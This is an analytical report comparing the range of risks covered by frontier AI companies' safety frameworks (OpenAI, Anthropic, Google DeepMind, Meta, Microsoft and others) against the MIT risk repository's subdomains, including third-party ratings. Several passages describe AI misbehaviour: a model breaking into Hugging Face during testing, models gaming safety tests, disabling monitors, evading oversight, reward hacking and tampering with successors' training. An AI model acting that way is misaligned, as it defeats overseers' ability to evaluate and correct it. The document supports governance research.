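The team also includes a creator of each tool. Alexander Saeri helped build the repository, and Davis developed the verbs. The paper declares no competing interests. Saeri has some professional interest in showing that the repository is useful, but also knows its definitions unusually well. The lack of a second coder seems a more serious problem, although anyone can check the placements because both documents are public.

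The study covers only one document from one company, so it can't show whether OpenAI covers more or fewer risks than its competitors. Coggins and colleagues list this narrow scope among the study's limitations and present the work as a proof of concept.

### Why nothing counts as a demand

The study's title claims that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". This claim depends on the scale of verbs and has little to do with the 24 subdomains, so a framework that covered all of them in the same way would still guarantee nothing by this standard.

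Coggins and colleagues rate OpenAI's commitments on testing and halting development as requests, because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and the chief executive can bypass its tests. Much of the wording still sounds like a demand. Every model within the framework's scope "undergoes" a set of automated tests before release, and if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

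By that reasoning, no voluntary company policy could be rated "demands", however strict its wording, so the top of the scale can't separate a strong framework from a weak one. The team also applies the rule inconsistently, because it uses the equally absolute "refuses" for the clause in the same PDF that stops the Safety Advisory Group from blocking the chief executive.

The finding is reasonable if it is read as mostly about who holds power at OpenAI. The chief executive has authority over the advisory group with or without the document, but nobody is certain to enforce the document against the chief executive.

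OpenAI applied its framework to Astra, a then-unreleased model, in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in the model. As the framework required, OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It cited the framework's definition of Critical when it explained the decision.

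OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold.

The framework thus seems to have influenced a costly decision, though it wasn't the only cause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing, and OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down.

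OpenAI continued some Astra training under tighter security, although the framework's instruction for a Critical model is to halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. This wasn't clearly a breach, because OpenAI had only preliminary evidence at that point and was tightening its safeguards. In 2025 the company had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, Astra was the first model to reach that level, and OpenAI seems to have applied the 2025 text unchanged. "Requests" is a fairly good description of the framework's instructions, because they influenced OpenAI's actions but left the company to decide how far to follow them.

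### OpenAI's other safety work

OpenAI answers the criticism of narrow coverage in the framework itself, which it describes as one part of a "safety stack" that also addresses many less severe harms. It says it set a high bar for including risks so that the worst ones would get the attention they need. In 2025, for instance, it moved persuasion out of the framework, and it now handles that risk through rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Whether a high bar justifies a short list depends partly on OpenAI's five criteria for choosing risks.

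Coggins and colleagues accept that OpenAI does more than the framework covers. They note that it tested its o3 and o4-mini models for disallowed content, bias, fairness, hallucinations (invented facts), the identification of people in images, and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions). These tests correspond roughly to subdomains 1.1, 1.2, 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1, all of which are marked only "allows" in the table. The table therefore shows only which tests OpenAI commits to in this document, not every risk it tests for.

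OpenAI has published a level of biological weapons capability that triggers particular safeguards, but Coggins and colleagues point out that its framework has no such guidelines for risks outside its priorities. OpenAI could find that bias had got worse in a new model and still release it without departing from the framework. None of the tests the researchers list covers harms such as inequality (6.2) or environmental damage (6.6).

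### Which version is in force now?

The April 2025 version still appears to be in force in December 2026. OpenAI has announced changes to it and published other documents alongside it, but does not seem to have released a third version.

The most important addition is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

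In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported, drawing on Axios, that OpenAI planned to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to connect its safeguards across training and release. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting that a training run is safe, and the company was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but OpenAI did not present it as a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

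A researcher who repeated the study on the Preparedness Framework alone should therefore get the same table. Adding the Frontier Governance Framework would change some cells. That framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also uses a lower threshold of harm, which a single incident meets if it kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

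| Subdomain | Verdict in the study | Likely verdict with the 2026 document | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Allows evaluation | Requests some research | OpenAI now lists influence operations and election interference as risks, but calls its approach "exploratory" |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Requests some evaluation | No change | Nuclear and radiological threats are in the category's name, but OpenAI still only researches them |
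| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Requests some research | Requests some evaluation | OpenAI now estimates how likely and how severe a loss of control would be |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Requests some evaluation | No change, but broader | The new risk levels include a model's ability to deceive and to evade monitoring |

Subdomain 4.1 shows how quickly such a table can go out of date. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the 2023 version of its framework, dropped it in 2025 and brought part of it back in 2026. But it thinks monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand, so a method that counts only planned evaluations would still give OpenAI a low score.

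The change to 7.1 is less certain. OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory, and they measure what a model can do more than what it tends to do, which points towards 7.2. The August changes are stronger evidence for 7.1 because they concern behaviour. OpenAI now monitors its more capable models for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If OpenAI writes these rules into a third version, 7.1 would move up however a coder interpreted the other document.

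The new document could also affect the "demands" row. California's law requires OpenAI to follow the framework it publishes, so an outside authority now backs some of its commitments. Coggins and colleagues did not analyse how regulation changes a document's force, and they might still object that OpenAI writes the commitments itself. The other 17 subdomains rated "allows" would probably keep that rating, since OpenAI's 2026 changes concern weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and control of its models.

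## How do other raters score the range of risks a company document covers?

Coggins and colleagues compared one company's framework with all 24 of the repository's subdomains. Two other organisations have rated many more companies. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, checks whether each framework covers four broad areas of risk, and cites the repository only as an example of the literature behind them. The Future of Life Institute has no fixed list of risks. It gives expert reviewers evidence arranged under SaferAI's headings and lets them decide how broad a framework should be. A project run by the MIT team also uses all 24 subdomains, but applies them mainly to laws and standards.

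### SaferAI's two criteria

SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. A company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. 25% means the framework partly addresses the point, with little detail, and 50% means the framework covers it moderately well but leaves important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

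Two of the 65 criteria concern the range of risks. Criterion 1.1.1 reads "Risks from literature and taxonomies are well covered", and criterion 1.1.2 reads "Exclusions are clearly justified and documented".

For 1.1.1, SaferAI gives three examples of the literature it means: the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues from which the MIT team built its Domain Taxonomy, a 2023 paper on catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the repository paper. It then names the main risks for chatbots:

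- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- manipulation or persuasion
- loss of control, including AI systems that carry out AI research on their own

A framework scores higher if it breaks loss of control into parts, such as self-replication and deception, and if it names the taxonomies or research behind its choice of risks.

This list is much shorter than those in the works SaferAI cites. Under the Domain Taxonomy's definitions, the four areas fall mainly into five subdomains (4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 7.1 and 7.2). A company could therefore get full marks for covering the literature without mentioning privacy, discrimination, jobs or emissions. Weidinger and colleagues' list covers all of those subjects but not loss of control, so the four areas don't summarize that list either.

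They match the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI much more closely. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet for its ratings lists four risks that the code's signatories must always treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a structured process to look for others. SaferAI acknowledges that its criteria resemble parts of the code.

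A company can satisfy 1.1.2 either by covering all the listed risks and breaking loss of control down into parts, or by giving a strong reason for each omission. The reason must be based on published research, the company's own threat modelling (working out how a harm could come about) or the judgement of named outside experts. The company earns extra credit for naming risks it might add later and the conditions they would have to meet.

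A framework that omits some of the risks can still satisfy SaferAI's criterion 1.1.1 if it gives good enough reasons for the omissions to score above 50% on criterion 1.1.2. No company has scored that high on 1.1.2.

### From two criteria to a score

SaferAI, for example, gave Anthropic and OpenAI 50% each for coverage and 10% each for justifying exclusions in its July 2025 scores, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced. The two criteria have equal weight, so each company scored (50 + 10) ÷ 2 = 30% for known risks.

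Known risks make up 40% of the score for identifying risks, the search for unknown risks 20%, and risk modelling 40%. Anthropic received 30%, 0% and 41% on these, which gives 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41, or about 28%. This score counts for a quarter of Anthropic's overall score.

Coverage and the justification of exclusions therefore each account for only 5% of the overall score (half of 40% of a quarter). If Meta raised its coverage from 25% to 100%, its overall score would rise by less than four points.

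The table shows SaferAI's later and fuller results for all twelve companies.

| Company | Coverage (1.1.1) | Justified exclusions (1.1.2) | Average of the two | Overall score, all 65 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 63% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 25% | 16% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 25% | 11% |
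| Meta | 25% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 18% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 13% | 18% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 13% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 10% | 8% |

Half the companies scored exactly 25% for coverage, and five scored zero for explaining what they had left out. The overall score is a poor guide to the range of risks a company covers. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind overall because it had made more detailed commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, even though Google DeepMind scored three times as much for coverage.

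These results predate the third version of Anthropic's policy, which came out in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so some of the figures have probably changed.

Some of the changes between the two sets of scores don't seem to reflect changes in the companies' frameworks. OpenAI rose from 50% to 75% for coverage and from 10% to 50% for justification, but its April 2025 framework was the current version throughout. SaferAI presumably scored the same document more generously the second time. Google DeepMind's rise from 25% to 75% is easier to explain, because the company published a new version in September 2025 that included harmful manipulation.

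### What the coverage scores were based on

SaferAI gave Meta 25% for coverage because Meta's framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. It left out nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, loss of control and automated AI research. Meta also cited no literature and did not explain why it chose those areas.

Meta publishes four conditions that a risk must meet to be included. There must be a plausible causal pathway to the harm, and the harm must be catastrophic, not possible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. SaferAI gave Meta 10% on justifying its exclusions because Meta doesn't say which condition each omitted risk fails. The omission of automated AI research stood out because OpenAI uses very similar conditions and tracks AI self-improvement.

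In its written findings, SaferAI makes the same complaint about OpenAI, which publishes its conditions but doesn't explain why the excluded risks fail them. Yet SaferAI gave OpenAI 50% for justification. Part of the difference may come from OpenAI's Research Categories, since SaferAI gives extra credit for naming risks that a company may track later.

OpenAI's Research Categories also helped it on coverage. SaferAI praised OpenAI for dividing loss of control into four of these categories. Although OpenAI only researches these risks and no longer covers persuasion, it received the same 75% as Google DeepMind, the only company to cover all four areas on SaferAI's list. Coggins and colleagues found planned tests for three of 24 subdomains in the same OpenAI document.

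Google DeepMind's 10% for justification seems inconsistent with the criterion. The company covers every listed area and breaks down loss of control by singling out instrumental reasoning, in which a model works out what would help it reach a goal, such as deceiving its overseers. Google DeepMind therefore has nothing left to justify under the first of the two routes. SaferAI may have found the breakdown insufficiently detailed. A score of 75% on this criterion would raise Google DeepMind's overall score from 20% to about 23%, above Meta's.

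Amazon's score seems to involve a clear mistake. Its framework covers offensive cyber operations, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SaferAI lists all of these in its explanation, then counts nuclear and radiological risks as missing. Amazon received 25%, the same as Meta, which covers less. Magic, which makes coding models, received 50% for a list that included cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication and "potentially" biological weapons.

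The difference between SaferAI's list and the repository is clearest for Cohere. Cohere is one of two companies whose frameworks cover unlawful discrimination, which belongs to subdomain 1.1, but it has the lowest coverage score of all. It declined to cover nuclear and radiological weapons or self-replicating AI because it considers research into their likelihood immature. SaferAI's list doesn't include discrimination, so Cohere gets no credit for covering it as a listed risk. Under the repository's list, covering discrimination would add a subdomain to Cohere's coverage that most other frameworks omit.

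One researcher gave the first scores for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. This is more checking than Coggins and colleagues describe, although the reviewers didn't rate the documents afresh. SaferAI also published its reasoning and the passages it relied on for every score, more than 100,000 words in all, so readers can find problems like Amazon's. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework. G42 finished third overall but received only 25% for coverage.

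### Looking for risks that are on no list

SaferAI also checks whether a company looks for risks that nobody has listed yet. A framework scores well if it commits the company to having both its own staff and outsiders search for such risks before deployment, and explains how much time, expertise and access to the model they will have. The usual method is open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model without a fixed set of dangers in mind.

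No company scored above 10%. Amazon scored highest because it described a network of red teamers who help it notice emerging capabilities. OpenAI's 2023 framework strongly emphasized "unknown unknowns", but the 2025 version dropped this emphasis. SaferAI thinks OpenAI would have scored higher if it had kept it.

Meta's 0% seems too low. In its framework, Meta promises a threat-modelling exercise whenever it expects a model to go well beyond the current frontier, to find out whether the model "may pose novel risks". Meta also plans workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes. SaferAI quotes both passages under risk modelling. It gave Meta 63%, the highest score, for handling new risks after deployment, so it may have counted the workshops there.

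The Future of Life Institute listed the workshops under "Identification of Unknown Risks" in its evidence sheet, and for Google DeepMind it quoted a promise to keep assessing whether other areas could produce severe risks. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 0% on this criterion too. The two raters differ partly because they interpret the heading differently, with SaferAI wanting a dedicated search of the model before release and the Institute also recording general promises to keep looking.

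### How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain, Safety Frameworks, has four indicators that correspond to SaferAI's four groups of criteria. The risk-identification indicator concerns how a company finds risks, through methods including literature reviews, red teaming and threat modelling, but doesn't specify which risks the company should find.

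The Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but the Institute's own reviewers do the scoring. Its July 2025 material included SaferAI's percentages. The evidence sheet for the Winter 2025 edition has the same headings for known risks, unknown risks and risk modelling, but gives a short description of each company instead of the percentages, alongside the relevant parts of the EU code.

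These descriptions let reviewers judge a company's reasons for themselves. According to the Winter sheet, for example, Anthropic consulted experts about highly persuasive AI and concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. Reviewers might disagree about whether this was a careful decision or an excuse. SaferAI's system reduces such explanations to a single number, which was 25% for Anthropic.

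For the Summer 2026 edition, the Institute collected evidence until 3 June and sent it to a panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI governance initiative. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field. They gave every company a letter from A+ to F in each of those domains, judged against absolute standards. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

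The Institute converts the letter grades into numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades for each domain. A company's overall grade is the average of its six domain grades. The individual reviewers' grades stay confidential.

Risk identification therefore has no published grade of its own. If a reviewer weighted the four Safety Frameworks indicators equally, risk identification would make up about 4% of the overall grade, and breadth would be only part of that.

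In the Safety Frameworks domain, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- although neither has published a full framework. The Future of Life Institute attributes those two grades largely to the Chinese regulations the companies work under. Since a company can earn a grade partly through its country's laws, the grades don't measure the coverage of a document.

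The Summer edition's comments on breadth are mostly about severe risks. The panel put OpenAI first in a separate domain, Risk Assessment, partly because it tests for a broader range of dangers, but that domain grades the tests companies have run, not the commitments in their frameworks. The Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to its framework. It faults xAI for "gaping holes" in its evaluations, including a lack of data on AI research. None of the Institute's main recommendations is to add privacy, job losses or emissions to a framework.

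Some of these broader subjects appear elsewhere in the Index. The Current Harms domain includes user privacy, watermarks on AI output, military use, serious incidents and several benchmarks (standard tests), one of which includes fairness. These indicators overlap with the repository's subdomains, but most grade a company's products and conduct, so a company could score well on privacy without mentioning it in its framework.

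Even this domain covers a much narrower range of risks than the repository. The Institute acknowledges that it does not properly capture harms such as concentration of power, effects on education, the erosion of independent thinking and environmental damage. It says many of these are hard to measure or to compare across companies, and plans to cover more of them in later editions.

### The AI Governance Map

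The repository's own team ran the project closest in method to the study by Coggins and colleagues. In October 2025, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) announced a pilot that used a language model to compare more than 950 governance documents with the MIT taxonomies. The team worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which supplied the documents from its AGORA archive.

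The team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET. It then used one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the rest. The current version, *The MIT AI Governance Map* from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, covers more than 1,000 documents from a 23 March 2026 copy of the archive. Visitors can look up how each document covers the risks, or compare coverage by sector and by stage of an AI system's life.

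A language model can rate many more documents than people can. Coggins and colleagues made 24 judgements, whereas comparing 1,000 documents with 24 subdomains takes 24,000. But the pilot's six documents give only 144 combinations of document and subdomain on which to compare the model with people. A rarely mentioned subject such as AI welfare may hardly appear in them, so the pilot may have revealed little about how well the model recognises it.

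The MIT AI Risk Initiative says it has evaluated the method's reliability but is still working on a systematic validation. For now, the team makes spot checks, uses the mistakes it finds to improve the tool, and asks readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

In the pilot, the three subdomains with the most coverage were 6.5 Governance failure, 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks, and 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability. The three with the least were 7.5 AI welfare and rights, 7.6 Multi-agent risks, and 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort.

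Governance failure (6.5) ranks first, but the ranking may overstate how much the documents cover it. Almost any law about AI creates rules or oversight, and a language model could easily count this as coverage of 6.5 even if the law never considers what happens when oversight fails. Human coders face the same difficulty. For example, the placement of OpenAI's self-improvement tests in 6.5 is debatable. If the model reads 6.5 broadly, governance failure ranks first mainly because the documents create rules or oversight.

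The low ranking of AI welfare and multi-agent risks is easier to believe, because few of the repository's sources discuss them either. Most researchers skipped these subjects because they are new, and lawmakers may have done so for the same reason.

The Map contains little information about frontier developers. AGORA is nominally an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents, and is meant to include most of what lawmakers, regulators and standard-setters have written about AI. Most of the documents in the Map come from the United States. A company's safety framework would fit AGORA's scope only as a "similar document", so the Map's totals describe public rules and can't replace a survey of company policies.

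They can still serve as a point of comparison. Coggins and colleagues found no commitment by OpenAI to test or do research in 18 subdomains, including security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency, which both rank near the top in public documents. The finding on security is open to dispute, but the contrast on transparency is harder to dismiss.

The same method could compare all the published frameworks with the 24 subdomains in an afternoon, but it would need new checks first. A model that agrees with people about the contents of a statute may not agree with them about a company policy full of conditional promises. Claude would also be rating its own developer's policy alongside competitors' policies. Running another developer's model on the same frameworks, and having people code a sample without seeing either model's results, would show whether this affects Claude's ratings.

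## Which subdomains do company frameworks rarely address?

Large developers' frameworks rarely address about 15 of the repository's 24 subdomains. The frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and AI systems that escape human control. They contain little or nothing about discrimination, privacy, misinformation, jobs or the environment.

Coggins and colleagues coded only OpenAI's framework. The table below covers six other companies, but it is an unofficial reading that no second coder has checked. It draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI document. For Amazon and xAI, it relies on METR's December 2025 list of the threats in each framework, which could miss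 later changes and passing mentions.

"Usually" means that at least four of the six companies treat the subject as something to test for, guard against or plan around. "Sometimes" means two or three do, and "rarely" means one or none, counting partial treatment.

| Subdomain | Addressed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Rarely | Microsoft mentions bias as a risk for its customers to manage |
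| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Rarely | None of the six |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Rarely | None of the six |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Rarely | None of the six |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Usually | Google DeepMind recommends security levels for model weights |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Rarely | Meta promises to test models against a standard that includes honesty |
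| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Rarely | None of the six |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Sometimes | Microsoft tracks the ability to distort beliefs at scale |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Usually | Google DeepMind has thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Sometimes | Meta covers large-scale scams and extortion |
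| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Rarely | None of the six |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Rarely | None of the six |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Rarely | Anthropic considers disruption to the global balance of power |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Rarely | None of the six |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | Rarely | None of the six |
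| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Sometimes | Anthropic makes commitments that depend on its competitors |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Sometimes | Google DeepMind considers AI progress that outruns society's ability to manage it |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Rarely | None of the six |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Usually | Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI |
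| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Usually | Google DeepMind has thresholds for automated AI research |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Rarely | Microsoft documents its models' limitations for customers |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Sometimes | Meta promises to report training changes that make models harder to interpret |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | Rarely | None of the six |
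| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Rarely | None of the six |

### The common core

All six companies cover chemical and biological weapons, which belong to subdomain 4.2. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta's risk areas don't include them. Anthropic's thresholds included them in 2025 but no longer do.

The companies also differ on whose attacks they worry about. Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

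Meta lists three outcomes, ranging from small groups of unskilled people having a known, medium-impact weapon to skilled teams designing a new one. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm. In April 2026, the company added a lower threshold for attacks that would cause "significant but not severe" harm.

Cyberattacks seem to be just as common a concern. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, has published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a threshold for them. Anthropic covers them instead in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet California's law, alongside all four types of unconventional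 weapon, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Someone who scored only the better-known policy would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had dropped two subjects.

Company frameworks have gaps even in subdomain 4.2, which they cover best. None of the six companies has a risk category for high explosives or for drones that choose their own targets. Anthropic names weapons development as a field in which automated research could threaten international security, but for now it tests only for automated AI research.

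Automated AI research, the other widely shared concern, falls under subdomain 7.2. A model meets Google DeepMind's higher threshold if it can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's threshold is met by a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or by a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly results from automation. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

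The companies also protect their model weights from theft, which is why the table lists subdomain 2.2 as "usually" addressed. They treat security mainly as a safeguard against the other risks. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends stronger security for a model that can automate AI research than for one that can help with a cyberattack, partly because a thief could use the research-automating model to build something more dangerous.

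### What recent revisions added

The first version of Microsoft's framework, from February 2025, tracked three capabilities: unconventional weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. A year later, the company added harmful manipulation and loss of control. Other companies made similar changes around the same time.

Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind still calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

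This change extends coverage to part of 4.1, which also includes surveillance and censorship. Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's definitions of manipulation mention neither. A government's use of a model to read its citizens' messages would clearly belong to 4.1 but would probably fall well below either company's threshold.

Subdomain 4.3, on fraud and scams, is easy to overlook because Meta places it under cybersecurity. One of Meta's three catastrophic cyber outcomes is large-scale loss from long-running scams and extortion. The capabilities Meta looks for include running tens of thousands of convincing social media and bank accounts and moving stolen money past anti-money-laundering controls. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold also overlaps with this subdomain, since an AI system could manipulate victims through individual conversations.

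The larger change concerns AI systems that act against their developers' wishes (7.1). Meta presented a new section on loss of control as one of the main additions to its framework. The section focuses on losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release or to monitor it afterwards, rather than listing the disasters that might follow. For example, a model might recognise a safety test and behave better during it, or disable the software that monitors it.

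Google DeepMind has a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches if it knows enough about its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Microsoft also defines loss of control as something a model is able to do.

Like OpenAI's risk levels, these definitions measure capability and so fit 7.2 better than 7.1. Most of the companies also consider a model's tendencies, but at a different stage. Google DeepMind may consider them when it decides how much risk remains. Anthropic promises to describe its models' "propensities" in regular risk reports. Meta plans to publish a specification of how each model should behave, including whether it accepts being shut down, and then test the model against it. It also promises to report undesirable behaviour that training has encouraged,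 such as reward hacking. The entry for 7.1 therefore rests partly on promises about reporting. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft now cover misalignment or loss of control. METR's December 2025 list includes loss of control for xAI, but neither misalignment nor loss of control for Amazon.

Several companies now also consider the risks of models that only their own staff are using. Anthropic expects the danger from misaligned AI to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about its own safety. Meta will regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and, where appropriate, send summaries to the authorities. No subdomain corresponds to internal use, so a score out of 24 doesn't reflect this change.

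Competition (6.4) and governance failure (6.5) also receive more attention than the list of thresholds suggests. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around what it calls a collective action problem: if one company pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and sets out three situations in which its rivals' behaviour would change its own:

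- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

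All three encourage more caution, whereas OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it relax its safeguards. Google DeepMind's approach is closer to OpenAI's. When judging the remaining risk of misuse, Google DeepMind may consider that another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections. Provisions that encourage caution and provisions that allow weaker safeguards both count as addressing 6.4, though they could lead to opposite decisions.

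On governance, Google DeepMind worries that rapid automated research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. In one of Meta's scenarios, new capabilities emerge faster than the company itself can evaluate them.

### The subjects that remain outside

Companies say they handle many other risks through separate policies. Their frameworks mention most of the remaining subdomains only in passing or not at all.

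**Discrimination and toxicity.** Microsoft is the only one of the six with an entry in this domain. It tells customers who build products with its models about remaining risks, "for example relating to bias or discrimination", and expects them to do further testing. Its framework sets no threshold for the model's behaviour towards different groups, and that behaviour can't delay a release.

The frameworks treat **privacy** as a reason to limit safety work. Anthropic may remove passages from its public risk reports to protect individuals, and Microsoft promises to respect privacy when it studies how people use its models. A model that reveals someone's medical history wouldn't reach any of the main thresholds.

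**Misinformation.** Meta plans to specify and test model behaviour, including honesty, which might catch some false answers. But subdomain 3.1 mostly covers mistakes, which an honest model can still make. None of the six frameworks covers the slow loss of a shared understanding of the world (3.2).

**Human-computer interaction.** Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold comes close to this domain because it considers how beliefs change over a series of conversations. But it classes manipulation as misuse, which requires someone who intends harm, so it doesn't cover a lonely user who comes to depend on a chatbot that nobody designed to exploit them. Anthropic considers heavy reliance on AI as a condition that would give a misaligned system more opportunity for sabotage, not as a harm to the people who rely on the system.

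**Jobs and inequality.** The thresholds for automated research measure with some care whether AI can replace AI researchers and at what price, because replacing them might affect the pace of AI development. The thresholds don't cover what would happen to the researchers, and no framework assesses whether AI can replace workers in other occupations, such as accountants or translators.

**Power.** Anthropic is the main exception. It chose which kinds of automated research to worry about partly by considering where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. It also recommends that all developers with highly capable models prevent insiders, including the chief executive, from using them to cause catastrophic harm, though it doesn't promise to meet this recommendation alone. It does plan to log all critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or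 models. Google DeepMind thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough for now against insiders who might misuse its models for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Neither company addresses the more ordinary risk in subdomain 6.1, that a few firms end up with most of the money.

**The environment.** Some frameworks refer to computing power, which is a rough guide to energy use, but not to address environmental harm. Microsoft, for instance, retests a model if further training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, but the electricity used doesn't trigger any action.

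**Lack of capability.** Subdomain 7.3 treats a model's failures as a hazard, while company frameworks usually treat them as evidence of safety. Google DeepMind accepts a model for release if it falls below every threshold, since it shouldn't be capable of contributing much to severe harm. Microsoft may cite tasks that a model reliably fails as evidence against a high risk rating. Both are reasonable ways to rule out help with a bioweapon, but the same lack of capability may leave the model unable to check a prescription correctly.

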